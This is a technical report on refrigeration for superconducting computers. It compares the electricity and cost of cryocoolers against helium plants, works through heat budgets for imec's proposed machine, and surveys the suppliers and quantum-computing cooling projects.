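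For a computer whose chips produce most of the heat at 4 K, 4,800 W/W is more accurate, because the builder has to buy enough coolers to remove the heat at 4.2 K, and any capacity left over at 45 K is wasted. If each PT425 had only 20 watts to remove at 45 K, its useful output would be 4.6 watts at 4.5 K, and its specific power would be about 2,800 W/W. With nothing to remove at 45 K, its specific power would be about 4,500 W/W, or 10 to 18 times that of a plant. A plant avoids most of this waste because its designers can size the turbines for the actual mix of heat loads, while a cryocooler comes with a fixed mix of capacities.

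Using the PT425, a pulse tube, also makes cryocoolers look somewhat less efficient than they can be. Sumitomo's RDE-418D4, a GM cooler, needs 1,260 W/W with both stages counted, about three to five times as much as a plant. Builders of quantum computers favor pulse tubes because they vibrate less. If superconducting logic can tolerate the vibration from a moving displacer, its builders could use GM coolers and save a quarter of the electricity.

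The RJT-100 needs the opposite correction, because its 14.1 kilowatts do not include a cooler for the shield. A separate machine providing 55 watts of cooling at 45 K, at 5% to 10% of the Carnot efficiency, would draw another 3 to 6 kilowatts. The combined system would then need 1,200 to 1,400 W/W with both temperatures counted. The RJT-100 uses a third as much electricity as the PT425 per watt of cooling at 4.2 K, but only 15% to 30% less when both have to cool a shield of that size.

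imec's shoebox design allows 500 kilowatts of electricity for 1 kilowatt of heat at the cold end, or 500 W/W. That is 14% of the Carnot efficiency, which an industrial helium plant can achieve. None of the cryocoolers in the table comes within a factor of two of it, even with the warm stage counted in full.

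## How much cooling a data-center machine would need

The heat that a refrigerator has to remove at 4 K comes partly from the circuits and partly from whatever connects them to warmer surroundings. A heat budget adds up the terms:

Q = Q_switching + Q_bias + Q_memory + Q_links + Q_leads + Q_radiation

imec's total for its shoebox machine is 1 kilowatt. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, describe one board of the same design in detail but leave the power breakdown for later work. Their component counts are enough for a rough estimate of most of the terms.

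### Switching, bias and clock power

In that design, a unit that performs one multiplication and one addition contains about 8,000 junctions. Twenty exaFLOPS means 10¹⁹ of these paired operations a second. If every junction switched once per pair, at imec's figure of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, the arithmetic units would give off 1.6 kilowatts of heat. The total of 1 kilowatt is possible only if no more than about 60% of the junctions switch each time and the rest of the machine gives off almost no heat.

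Working circuits suggest a higher figure. A 2021 presentation from SEMI, the chip-industry association, lists an adder with 1,600 devices that dissipates 2.5 microwatts at 12 gigahertz, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per device per clock tick. The title of the 2013 paper on that adder gives less than a microwatt at 10 gigahertz, which would be about half as much energy per device per tick. At those energies, the arithmetic in a 20-exaFLOPS machine would give off roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts of heat.

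Bias is the steady current that holds each junction close to its switching point. In standard RSFQ circuits, it flows through resistors that give off heat even when nothing switches. Mukhanov (2023), in *Energy-Efficient Single Flux Quantum Technology*, attributes most of the power dissipation in such circuits to these resistors. *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005), a US National Security Agency study of whether superconducting logic could replace silicon in the agency's largest computers, gives a junction's dissipation as about 0.7 × I_c × V_b, where I_c is the critical current and V_b is the supply voltage. For 100 microamperes and 2 millivolts, this is 0.14 microwatts, about 14 times the heat from switching even at 100 gigahertz.

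Holmes lists almost the same value, 0.13 microwatts, for today's RSFQ. At that value, the 5 × 10¹¹ junctions he counts in the imec design would dissipate 65 kilowatts, and the circuits would need a supply current of 26 million amperes. No large machine could use this kind of logic. The pulse-conserving logic in imec's design has no bias resistors and draws its power from an alternating current that also serves as the clock. A resonant network of superconducting wires and capacitors distributes this current, and any losses in the network add to the heat at 4 K.

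A simulation of control circuits for quantum computers, summarized by Holmes, shows how much bias resistors affect the number of qubits a refrigerator can support. The simulated refrigerator had 1.5 watts of cooling to spare at 4 K. With all the control electronics at room temperature, it could support only 1,700 qubits because the cables let in too much heat. Building some of the control circuits in RSFQ at 4 K raised the limit to 4,600 qubits, and using a version of RSFQ without bias resistors raised it to 59,000.

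### Memory and wiring

Cables were also the largest source of heat in the Hybrid Technology Multithreaded project, an early American design for a petaflop machine. According to the NSA, the machine's circuits would have given off as little as several hundred watts at 4 K, but the cables to its warm memory would have let in kilowatts of heat. The NSA panel concluded that such a machine might need millions of high-speed connections if the memory stayed at room temperature.

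Designers have since moved the memory into the refrigerator. Each board in Kundu's design has fast superconducting memory at 4 K and 2 terabytes of ordinary DRAM at 77 K, where cooling takes less electricity. Hansen and Tatkowski estimate that large helium plants use about 5 watts of electricity for each watt of heat they remove at 77 K. A hundred boards would hold 200 terabytes of DRAM. If the chips gave off 0.1 watts per gigabyte, they would draw 20 kilowatts, and cooling them would take another 100 kilowatts.

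*Thermal Optimization of Hybrid Cryogenic Computing Systems* (Zhuldassov, Bairamkulov and Friedman, 2023) presents an algorithm for choosing the temperature at which each part of a system should run. The algorithm lists the power and delay of each part at every available temperature and discards combinations that are too slow. It then adds the power needed to remove heat that flows from warmer parts to colder ones, and picks the combination with the lowest total power.

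In Kundu's design, this heat flows through 30,000 thin copper wires that link the processors at 4 K to the memory at 77 K. The wires are 30 millimeters long and have a combined cross-section of 0.37 square millimeters. By a rough estimate, they would conduct 0.2 to 0.7 watts into each board, depending on the copper's purity, or 20 to 70 watts for 100 boards.

The performance results, however, are based on a much faster link. The wires are supposed to carry 30 terabytes a second, or 0.47 terabytes a second for each of the board's 64 processors, but the headline comparisons use 16 terabytes a second per processor. That would take 34 times as many wires and raise the heat they conduct to between 0.6 and 2.5 kilowatts for 100 boards. The paper's wire count may also be too low, because 30,000 wires at the stated 1 gigabit a second carry 30 terabits a second, an eighth of 30 terabytes. Designers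 could reduce the heat by sending data faster over each wire or by keeping more data at 4 K. The board has about 4 gigabytes of shared superconducting memory, enough for the working data of a small language model but not a large one.

Links to room temperature let in more heat for the same amount of data. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a talk from the US defense research agency DARPA, says heat from interconnects limits the power left for computing in the cold. The simulation that Holmes summarizes assumes 31 milliwatts of heat for each 10-gigabit coaxial cable from 300 to 4 K. Carrying one terabyte a second would take 800 of these cables and add 25 watts. The NSA's estimate was only 50 microwatts per signal line. Its panel favored thin ribbon cables, which can give up part of their heat at a warmer stage.

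Optical fiber conducts very little heat and works well for bringing data in. Sending data out is harder, because a laser at 4 K dissipates about 1 milliwatt per channel, 20 times the NSA's figure for a wire. In a 2024 talk on imec's design, *Superconducting Array of Arrays for Acceleration of Transformers*, Perumkunnil, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues list the links to main memory and to room temperature among the problems that still need work.

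Power leads are a problem mainly for circuits that run on direct current. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, so even the best pair of metal leads from room temperature brings in about 0.09 watts of heat per ampere. An RSFQ chip with a million junctions needs about 53 amperes, and its leads would add 5 watts, nearly 40 times the heat from its bias resistors. Below 77 K, leads made of a high-temperature superconductor can avoid most of this heat.

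Thermal radiation adds little to the cooling load of a large machine. A square meter of perfectly black surface absorbs 460 watts from walls at room temperature but only 0.23 watts from a shield at 45 K, and polished metal absorbs far less.

### Published budgets

In *Energy-Efficient Superconducting Computing*, Holmes, Ripple and Manheimer (2013) studied machines of 1 to 1,000 petaFLOPS that used niobium circuits and commercially available refrigerators. They found that such machines could compete with conventional ones on power consumption if several components met their goals, and that both cache and main memory would have to work at cryogenic temperatures.

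A year earlier, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had reached a less favorable conclusion. Its report, *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012), compared superconducting logic with 28-nanometer silicon chips. A silicon gate used 200 attojoules (1 attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while a superconducting gate used 0.4, or 120 including refrigeration at 300 W/W. The advantage was much larger for moving data. Sending a bit one millimeter took 100,000 attojoules in silicon and less than 1,000 in a superconductor. JASON advised against building a petascale superconducting processor because it did not expect the logic to beat silicon in speed or energy within a decade.

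The published comparisons differ in what they count and in the silicon they use as a baseline:

| Source | Heat at 4 K | Specific power assumed | Conventional baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardley and colleagues | 0.4 aJ per gate | 300 W/W | 28 nm silicon | 1.7 times less energy per gate |
| imec | 1 kW at 20 exaFLOPS | 500 W/W | 7 nm silicon | 100 times the energy efficiency |
| Perumkunnil and colleagues | up to 62 aJ per operation (implied) | 325 W/W | "conventional systems" | about 100 times the energy efficiency |
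| Kundu and colleagues | – | – | 64 Nvidia H100s | 3.5–4.4 times faster training, 9–11 times faster inference |

The two imec estimates roughly agree, since 1 kilowatt for 20 exaFLOPS is 50 attojoules per operation. But Perumkunnil and colleagues also give 290 attojoules for a single junction transition, more than a whole operation would use at their stated efficiency. Even if that figure includes refrigeration, it corresponds to about 0.9 attojoules at 4 K, which is 45 times imec's usual value.

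The comparison with the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, covers only speed. It uses equal numbers of processors rather than processors of equal power, and each superconducting processor has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100.

Such projections go out of date quickly. An undated article in R&D World projected that an exascale superconducting computer would draw 2 megawatts, including cooling, against 200 megawatts for a conventional one. In 2022 Frontier, a conventional machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed one exaFLOPS at about 21 megawatts.

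### The break-even condition

A superconducting machine saves electricity only if its heat at 4 K, multiplied by the specific power of its refrigerator, comes to less than the power of a conventional machine that does the same work. Ambature's *Efficient Computing Comparison of Cryogenic Versus Non Cryogenic Computing Systems*, a memo from a superconductor company, also counts the cooling that the conventional machine needs:

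E = (1 + C) / (1 + N)

C is the refrigerator's specific power, and N is the electricity the conventional machine uses for cooling per watt of computing. To break even, the cold circuits must dissipate E times less power than the conventional ones. If N is 0.2, a plausible value for an ordinary data center, E is about 330 for a helium plant at 400 W/W and about 4,000 for a PT425 pulse tube cooler at 4,800 W/W.

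JASON's gates, which dissipate 500 times less than silicon ones, pass the first test but fail the second. Whether a machine saves any electricity can therefore depend on the choice of refrigerator. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) uses 1,000 W/W as a conservative figure for small laboratory systems, but a PT425 needs well over that when most of the heat is at 4 K.

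Matching the full imec machine's 20 exaFLOPS would take about 20,000 H100s at their peak rate of 0.99 petaFLOPS, and these would draw 14 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each. A superconducting machine cooled by a helium plant would break even with them on power if it released 35 kilowatts of heat at its cold end. With PT425s, the break-even point would be just under 3 kilowatts.

imec's 1 kilowatt is below both limits. If the arithmetic gives off 5 to 10 kilowatts and the memory links add up to 2.5, the machine would still save electricity on a plant but would waste it on PT425s. Better silicon makes the test harder. Against a chip ten times as efficient as the H100, the limit on a plant would be 3.5 kilowatts, which imec's own estimate would meet and the higher one would not.

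Small machines face another obstacle, because they need a whole cooler even if they use only part of its capacity. imec's modeling puts the break-even point at tens to hundreds of petaFLOPS. A 2-watt GM cooler draws 7.5 kilowatts however little heat the chips produce. That is as much power as 11 H100s draw, and they deliver a combined 11 petaFLOPS. By imec's figures, a superconducting machine of that speed would give off only about half a watt, or about a quarter of the cooler's capacity.

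### From 1 watt to 1 kilowatt

In imec's design, 10 watts corresponds to one board and 1 kilowatt to the full stack of 100 boards. The table shows what it would take to cool four sizes of machine with PT425s, with Sumitomo's 9-watt RJT-100, and with a helium plant. The cooler counts are rounded up and exclude spares.

| Heat at 4 K | PT425s | Electricity | RJT-100s | Electricity | Electricity for a helium plant |
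|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W | 1 | 13 kW | 1 | 14 kW | – |
| 10 W | 4 | 52 kW | 2 | 28 kW | – |
| 100 W | 38 | 490 kW | 12 | 170 kW | 55–130 kW |
| 1 kW | 371 | 4.8 MW | 112 | 1.6 MW | 0.25–0.45 MW |

The range for a 100-watt plant assumes the plant is as efficient as laboratory liquefiers, which reach 5% to 12% of Carnot efficiency. The RJT-100 figures leave out the separate coolers that its shields need. At 1 kilowatt, the PT425s would also provide 20 kilowatts of cooling at 45 K, but a compact machine could not use most of it.

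*Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) gives a much lower figure for pulse tubes, about 1,500 W/W at the coldest stage. That figure makes sense only if it also includes the cooling at the warm stage.

### When to switch to a plant

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Joshi's examples, 371 PT425s would use $4.2 million of electricity a year and a 1-kilowatt plant $0.2 million to $0.4 million. The NSA study fitted a curve to the prices of helium refrigerators, in millions of 1997 dollars:

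cost = 1.77 × (kilowatts of cooling)^0.7

A plant with ten times the capacity costs only five times as much. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so a 1-kilowatt plant would cost about $3.6 million today and a 100-watt plant about $0.7 million, excluding buildings and pipework. Compared with running PT425s, the larger plant would save enough on electricity to pay for itself in about a year, even if the PT425s were free. The smaller plant would take about two years.

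At 10 watts, the electricity for four PT425s costs only about $46,000 a year, too little to justify a plant. A plant starts to make sense over pulse tubes at some tens of watts, and over RJT-100s at a higher load. At 100 watts, a plant would save at most $100,000 a year over a dozen RJT-100s, so the decision would depend mostly on the price of the coolers and how much the owner valued simple operation. By 1 kilowatt, a plant is a better choice than either type of cooler.

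If four compressors fit in the space of one server rack, the compressors for the full machine would also fill more than 90 racks. imec describes its cooling equipment as commercially available cryocoolers the size of three server racks. At four compressors per rack, that space could serve a dozen PT425s, which would remove 32 watts, enough for three boards.

Getting the heat out of a shoebox is also difficult with so many separate coolers. Copper conducts roughly 600 watts per meter per kelvin at 4 K, so a solid link that carried 1 kilowatt over a meter with a temperature drop of 0.2 K would need a cross-section of about 8 square meters. Liquid helium would have to flow through or past the boards instead. The builder would then have to install helium pipes anyway, which removes much of the appeal of using many small coolers.

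Cryocoolers do have an advantage in reliability. Losing one of 371 removes 0.3% of the cooling, and a few spares can cover the loss. But at the 25,000-hour maintenance interval the NSA study gives for pulse tubes, a 1-kilowatt machine would need about 130 services a year. An equivalent set of 500 GM coolers, at 10,000 hours per cold head, would need about 440. Those intervals date from 2005 and may be longer now.

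A single compressor trip or control fault can stop the whole plant. Hansen and Tatkowski recommend one or two spare units for each critical component and a target of more than 99.982% availability, which means less than about 95 minutes of downtime a year. They also suggest a reserve of liquid helium to keep the machine cold during short failures. A 1-kilowatt load boils off about 1,400 liters an hour, so covering even one hour takes a large tank. Valves that isolate each section let technicians repair one part while the rest keeps running, and some particle accelerators already use them.

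Builders of quantum computers are close to facing the same decision. Quartz reported in 2026 that IBM's Quantum System Two at the Japanese research institute RIKEN uses nine pulse tube coolers. If each removed 2.7 watts, together they would remove about 24 watts, near the bottom of the range where a plant starts to become cost-effective. Hansen and Tatkowski report that the University of Illinois is already designing a large helium system for its quantum technology park.

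## Who makes cryocoolers and helium refrigeration plants

Factories produce cryocoolers in series, mostly for hospital scanners, while engineering companies design most large helium plants for a particular customer, usually a physics laboratory or a gas producer. Few companies make both. The two industries also need different inputs, so a shortage that hurt one could leave the other unaffected. For example, 4 K cryocoolers need rare-earth regenerator material, which helium plants do not.

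### Sumitomo's range

Sumitomo Heavy Industries, a Tokyo company that also builds ships, excavators and forging presses, is the best-known maker of 4 K cryocoolers. It entered the business in 1983 with 10 K GM coolers for cryopumps, which keep the vacuum clean in chip-making equipment by freezing stray gas onto a cold panel. In 1995 it started making 4 K models for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, whose superconducting magnets sit in liquid helium. In the early 2000s it bought the American maker IGC-APD Cryogenics and the cryogenics business of Japan's Daikin. This history comes from the company's slides for a meeting of astroparticle physicists (Sumitomo Heavy Industries, 2012).

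Sumitomo makes its coolers in Japan, the Philippines and the United States. In *Industrial cooling solutions by Sumitomo*, a 2021 talk from the company's European branch, Euler describes Manila as the center of low-cost manufacturing. Sumitomo's Chinese offices handle sales and service.

The SHI Cryogenics Group, Sumitomo's cooler division, lists seven sizes of 4 K GM cooler in a catalog and also sells pulse tubes and the larger GM-JT machines. The table shows these alongside models from Cryomech and CSIC Pride.

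| Maker | Type | Cooling at 4.2 K |
|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo | GM, seven sizes | 0.16, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.8 W on a 50-hertz supply; the largest gives 2.0 W at 60 hertz |
| Sumitomo | Pulse tube | 1.5 and 2.0 W |
| Sumitomo | GM-JT | 8.5 or 9.0 W, depending on how it connects to the load |
| Sumitomo | Pulse tube with a JT stage (prototype) | 9.0 W |
| Cryomech | Pulse tube, two largest models | 2.7 and 5.0 W |
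| CSIC Pride | GM | about 1.5 W |

The prototype in the table would suit machines that cannot tolerate a vibrating displacer. *Lineup of High Capacity 4K JT Cryocoolers* (Nagai and Sasazaki, 2024) reports that it draws 21.1 kilowatts, or about 2,340 watts per watt of cooling. That is half as much as a PT425 needs, though the figure comes from a test of a single unit. Nagai and Sasazaki expect the prototype to vibrate about as little as an ordinary pulse tube.

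Sumitomo developed the 9-watt machines with particle accelerators in mind. Laboratories in Japan and the United States have designed compact accelerators that need no helium plant. Each would need several ordinary coolers, because a single cooler removes only 1 to 2 watts, according to a 2023 talk by Sumitomo Heavy Industries. Iino and Ikeda expect such accelerators to be simpler and cheaper than ones that rely on a helium liquefier. Builders of superconducting logic would want much the same kind of cooler.

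The GM-JT cooler chills its helium with a smaller cooler, which Nagai and Sasazaki identify as the RDE-418D4. Sumitomo designed that model for MRI scanners and makes it in quantity. Only the JT circuit, with its heat exchangers and separate compressor, is specific to the GM-JT machine.

### Does Sumitomo dominate the market?

The strongest claim appears in the 2012 slides, where Sumitomo put its share of MRI applications above 95%. Sumitomo did not specify there whether this means coolers sold that year or coolers in use, or whether it includes older scanners whose coolers chill only a radiation shield. The figure is 14 years old and comes from a seller's presentation to potential customers.

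Later descriptions of the market agree with it but give no number. MarketsandMarkets, a market-research firm, calls Sumitomo a market leader in coolers for MRI. In its announcement of the RJT-100, Sumitomo's SHI Cryogenics Group claims "the most extensive installed base of cryocoolers worldwide" but does not say how large that base is. xrayn's *Sumitomo Cold Head (MRI Cryocooler)*, a page on an anonymous technical wiki, reports that most conventional scanners from GE, Siemens and Philips use the same Sumitomo cold head, with Cryomech as the main alternative. None of this is strong evidence by itself, and part of it is advertising, but Sumitomo very probably still supplies a large majority of MRI coolers. It is much less certain that its share is still 95%, since Chinese companies now make many scanners and can buy coolers from a domestic supplier.

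MRI market share is relevant to computing because the coolers are the same. Someone building superconducting logic that gives off 2 watts of heat could order the same RDE-418D4 that scanner companies buy. Sumitomo's MRI production is therefore probably the largest existing source of coolers for such a machine.

A supplier's share of the MRI market is a poor guide to whether a computer builder could buy coolers from another company. A scanner company that changes its cooler has to test the whole magnet again and may need new medical-device approval, so it has good reason to stay with one supplier for decades. A computer builder has no such history. A competitor with 3% of the MRI market could still make an adequate cooler, but the builder would need to know how fast it could expand production.

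Sumitomo's lead is also much weaker in pulse tubes, the type that quantum computers use. In 2012 its largest pulse tube on sale or in testing removed about 1 watt of heat at 4.2 K, and a 1.5-watt model was in development. Sumitomo took another decade to reach 2 watts. By then Cryomech was already selling a 2.7-watt model, and it now has a 5-watt one.

Bluefors, a Finnish maker of dilution refrigerators, has owned Cryomech, of Syracuse, New York, since 2023. Competitors of Bluefors also rely on Cryomech's pulse tubes. According to the conference abstracts in *Cryogenics for Quantum Applications*, the French gas company Air Liquide has a subsidiary, CryoConcept, that has sold dilution refrigerators for 20 years. *The challenges of scaling the cryogenic infrastructure for quantum computing* (2025), by Crispel, Bernhardt and colleagues at Air Liquide, sketches a cryostat for quantum processors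 with eight Cryomech PT425 pulse tubes on top.

Sumitomo's position may be strongest in GM-JT coolers. Its 2012 slides describe the type as having "only one manufacturer". A monopoly on these coolers would matter mainly for machines that give off about 10 to a few hundred watts, which is too much for a handful of ordinary coolers and too little to make a helium plant the obvious choice. A buyer who could not get an RJT-100 could use five RDE-418D4s or two PT450s instead, but would pay for more electricity.

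### Other makers, including Chinese ones

MarketsandMarkets names Cryomech, Advanced Research Systems, Brooks Automation and Chart Industries in the United States and DH Industries in the Netherlands as major cryocooler companies. Many of their products cannot cool a niobium chip. Brooks, a maker of robots for chip factories, entered the field in 2005 by buying the cryopump maker Helix Technology. DH Industries is known for Stirling machines, which usually work far above 4 K. Advanced Research Systems makes 4 K GM coolers, mainly for laboratory instruments. In Japan, Ulvac Cryogenics makes cryopumps and GM coolers.

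Cryopump makers could produce more 4 K coolers than their present sales suggest. A 4 K cooler has the same kind of compressor, displacer, valve and seals as the 10 K coolers used in cryopumps, and the main addition is the rare-earth material in its coldest regenerator. Sumitomo moved from 10 K to 4 K coolers itself, and was selling the colder ones within five years of the 1990 experiment that showed rare earths would work.

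In China, CSIC Pride, a Nanjing company in the state shipbuilding group, sells 4 K GM coolers with a capacity of about 1.5 watts. On capacity alone, they match Sumitomo's RDK-415D, for years a standard MRI cooler, and are about one product generation behind its RDE-418D4. A machine that needs 1 kilowatt of cooling at 4 K would take about 670 of the Chinese coolers instead of 500 RDE-418D4s, which is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive.

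Capacity is also the easiest specification to match. Hospitals care more about how long a cooler runs without maintenance, which they cannot verify from a catalog.

### How many coolers exist, and how many more could be made

Industry estimates suggest that about 50,000 MRI scanners are in use and around 5,000 are sold each year. A typical scanner has one cold head, so if Sumitomo supplies 80% to 95% of these cold heads, roughly 40,000 or more of its coolers are in hospitals. Sumitomo also has coolers in laboratories and a large number of 10 K coolers in cryopumps.

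Annual production is harder to estimate because of replacements. If hospitals change a cold head every three to five years, 50,000 scanners need 10,000 to 17,000 replacements a year, but many of these are rebuilt units. Including cold heads for new scanners, production of new 4 K cold heads is probably between 5,000 and 15,000 a year. The true figure could easily be outside that range, but it is in the thousands.

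The 500 coolers for a 1-kilowatt machine would then be two to five weeks of world production. Scanner companies have standing orders, so a builder would probably wait months rather than weeks, but one such machine would not strain the industry. A hundred of them would need as many coolers as all the world's hospitals have now.

The market for pulse tubes is much smaller. IBM's Quantum System Two at RIKEN has nine pulse tubes, so the 371 PT425s needed for 1 kilowatt of cooling would be enough for 41 such machines. Cryomech could easily need a large part of a year to fill an order of that size. The GM-JT cooler is a new product with few customers so far, and an order for it might take even longer.

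The computers that exist today need very few coolers. Lei and colleagues describe a desktop quantum computer concept from the company Equal1 that runs on a single RDK-101D. They say Equal1 could develop it quickly because the cooler was readily available. A test chip from a company like Snowcap could use the same kind of off-the-shelf cooler.

### Service and spare parts

The service interval for GM cold heads is still 10,000 hours, as it was in the NSA study in 2005. The SHI Cryogenics Group recommends servicing the RDE-418D4 every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running, and the F-50 compressor that drives it every 30,000 hours. Nagai and Sasazaki also give 10,000 hours as the shortest service interval for any part of the RJT-100.

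A machine with 500 RDE-418D4s would need 440 cold-head services and 146 compressor services a year, or roughly 11 a week. With 112 RJT-100s instead, it would need about 98 cold-head services a year, not counting services for the compressors or the separate shield coolers. Sumitomo presents reduced maintenance as one of the main reasons to buy the larger cooler.

The parts that wear out are fairly ordinary mechanical ones. Euler describes a new single-stage cooler with a low-wear valve and a new seal, both meant to lengthen the service interval. Compressors need maintenance mainly because of their oil, and Lei and colleagues report that better oil separators and greater resistance to fouling have reduced that work.

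Independent workshops already rebuild Sumitomo's cold heads. The SHI Cryogenics Group claims in its advertising that its own rebuilt units last two or three times as long and contain only new parts, while others reuse parts from old units. If that is true, an owner cut off from Sumitomo could keep a GM cooler running but would have to service it two or three times as often. The machine with 500 coolers would then need up to 1,300 cold-head rebuilds a year, enough work for a dedicated workshop. Hospitals are also a source of used cold heads, since scanners from different manufacturers use the same models.

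### Who makes the regenerator material

The supply chain for regenerator material starts in China, which refines nearly all of the world's heavy rare earths, including holmium and erbium. Manufacturers then make the refined metal into an alloy and form the alloy into hard, smooth spheres a few tenths of a millimeter across. Poorly made spheres crack under the pulsing gas and turn to dust, which obstructs the flow and wears out the seals.

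Japanese companies developed much of this second stage. Toshiba took part in the 1990 experiment that first reached 4.5 K with erbium-nickel. Its former materials subsidiary, which now belongs to the ceramics company Niterra, became a commercial supplier of the alloy spheres. Konoshima Chemical has made the ceramic materials, such as gadolinium oxysulfide. A Chinese cooler maker would have easier access to the metal but would have to match the quality of the Japanese spheres.

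The cooler maker decides how to layer the materials. Lei and colleagues modeled several combinations on a computer before building the prototypes that led to Sumitomo's 20% gain in capacity. A competitor can cut open a cold head to see how that model is layered, but this doesn't show how to improve the layering.

Cryocoolers need little holmium. At a kilogram per cooler, 500 coolers would need half a ton, or between 0.5% and 5% of a year's world production, depending on which production estimate is right. A cooler company could store several years' supply in one room, and a computer builder who bought finished coolers would not need to store any.

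### Linde and Air Liquide

Linde and Air Liquide, both European, have long led the market for large helium plants. They built the refrigerators for the Large Hadron Collider, and they also supply gas producers, who need plants to liquefy helium for transport. Linde Engineering (2025) says that it has installed more than 500 cryogenic plants and that it is one of very few companies with the expertise to build one for a large quantum computer. The American company Chart Industries became another competitor in 2021 when it bought Cryo Technologies, which makes helium and hydrogen liquefiers.

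Both European companies now see quantum computing as a market. Crispel and colleagues compare two designs for a row of quantum processors. In the first, 104 PT425 cryocoolers sit on 13 connected cryostats spanning 19.5 meters. The cryocoolers remove 280 watts at 4 K and 5 kilowatts at 45 K, and draw 1,350 kilowatts. In the second, a central plant feeds liquid helium to the cryostats through a single pipeline. The plant removes 850 watts at 4 K and 2 kilowatts at 70 K, and draws 350 kilowatts.

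The plant provides three times as much cooling at 4 K for about a quarter of the electricity. This overstates its advantage for quantum processors, because the pulse tubes also do much more cooling at the warmer stage. Air Liquide's own conversion puts the total load at 4.5 K at 750 watts for the pulse tubes and 1,050 watts for the plant. On that basis, the pulse tubes need about 1,800 watts of electricity per watt of cooling (W/W) and the plant about 330, which makes the plant a little over five times as efficient. For superconducting logic, which gives off most of its heat at 4 K, the unadjusted figures of 4,800 W/W for the pulse tubes and 410 W/W for the plant are more accurate.

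Air Liquide would profit from selling the plant, but its figures agree well with Hansen and Tatkowski's, and it is more candid than they are about losses. Crispel and colleagues expect the helium distribution pipes to lose about 30% of the cooling, which still leaves the plant far ahead.

This design is not yet for sale. Air Liquide is developing it in CRYONEXT, a French program with €34 million over six years, 16 academic partners and 14 companies. As of October 2025, decisions were scheduled for that November on whether to begin the research phase and for early 2028 on whether to build a demonstrator. Besides the refrigerator, the partners have to develop the distribution pipes, compact thermal connections to each cryostat, and cabling dense enough for racks of processors. For the pipes, they can use accelerator designs. Spiral2, at the GANIL laboratory in France, already feeds 19 cryostats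 from one line, with a separate valve box for each.

### What quantum projects are building

Quantum computers are the closest precedent for a data center cooled by a helium plant, and the most ambitious project is PsiQuantum's. The California company computes with photons, and its chips need cooling only to about 4 K, while most superconducting qubits need millikelvin temperatures. A helium plant can therefore cool the chips directly, as it could cool superconducting logic.

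| Site | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab, Heavy Assembly Building | 625 W at 4.5 K | In place; built up for physics experiments |
| Fermilab, Cryomodule Test Facility | up to 500 W, at temperatures down to 2 K | In place; tests accelerator parts |
| SLAC, near Palo Alto | two plants of 4 kW at 2.0 K | In place; PsiQuantum uses the site for tests |
| PsiQuantum, Brisbane | not announced | Ordered from Linde in May 2025 |
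| Illinois quantum park, Chicago | not announced | $200 million in state funding |
| Air Liquide's design | 850 W at 4 K | Decision on a demonstrator due in 2028 |

PsiQuantum says Linde will build and test the Brisbane plant before installing it at the site. The plant will cool tens of thousands of photonic chips in cabinets that communicate over ordinary optical fiber. The announcement gave neither the cooling capacity nor the price. Nundah News' *Quantum Cooling Facility to Power Computer Project Near Brisbane Airport* puts the facility at nearly 3,437 square meters, about half a soccer field. It also reports that Queensland committed 470 million Australian dollars to the project and that the federal government matched this. That money covers the whole computer, so it is a poor guide to the cost of cooling.

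The build time is also uncertain. PsiQuantum originally aimed to have the Brisbane computer running by the end of 2027. It signed the contract with Linde in May 2025, which left about two and a half years for the plant and everything that depends on it. The builder of a superconducting computer of similar size would probably have to order the cooling plant before finishing the chips.

PsiQuantum is testing equipment at SLAC, a US national laboratory whose plants cool a 700-meter accelerator. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says in its profile *PsiQuantum utility-scale quantum service* that the cryoplant there has more than 30 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K. The figure is plausible. By Hasan and colleagues' ratio, two plants of 4 kilowatts each at 2.0 K would together use about as much electricity as 26 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K, and the plants also cool the accelerator's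 shields.

Sacra also reports that Illinois committed $500 million to its quantum park in Chicago, including $200 million for a cryogenic plant. Adjusted for inflation, the NSA study's price curve gives about $38 million for a 30-kilowatt refrigerator. On the same curve, $200 million would buy more than 300 kilowatts, twice the 4.5 K capacity of the Large Hadron Collider. Most of that money is presumably for buildings, power supply, pipes and spare equipment, which the curve leaves out. Prices may also have risen faster than inflation.

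Judging by the Illinois figure, a plant for superconducting logic could cost several times the refrigerator's price. At the same factor of five, a 1-kilowatt plant would cost about $18 million instead of $3.6 million. Its electricity savings over PT425s would then take almost five years to cover that cost, instead of one, although the builder would also avoid buying 371 coolers. Small plants may not need such elaborate buildings, and a generous public budget may explain part of the difference.

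The quantum research center at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, plans to develop helium plants for quantum data centers with the refrigerator makers Bluefors and Maybell Quantum Industries, according to SQMS Center's *Large-Scale Cryogenics*. Fermilab is starting from equipment it already owns. The 625-watt plant in its Heavy Assembly Building used to serve a particle detector. By imec's estimate of 10 watts per board, the plant could cool 62 of the 100 boards in the shoebox computer.

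Physics laboratories in many countries own plants of this size, and some plants remain after the experiments they were built for have ended. A government or company that wanted to try one large superconducting machine could install it at an idle plant and avoid the price of a new plant and the wait for it.

### Fullcryo

The "very few companies" Linde mentions now include at least one in China, Fullcryo, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016. *Exploring Fullcryo's Helium Refrigeration and Liquefaction Platform*, an advertising feature in Cold Facts, lists standard refrigerators of 160 to 1,400 watts at 4.5 K and custom ones above 1,500 watts, and includes a photograph of a 4,000-watt unit. It also lists liquefiers that produce 40 to 400 liters of liquid helium an hour, with larger ones made to order.

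Fullcryo is also seeking American customers. Its US branch offers to design a system, fit the pipes and controls, start it up and maintain it. The refrigerators arrive as modules on steel frames, which should shorten installation, and they do not need liquid nitrogen to cool down. Fullcryo advertises them for quantum computing, among other uses.

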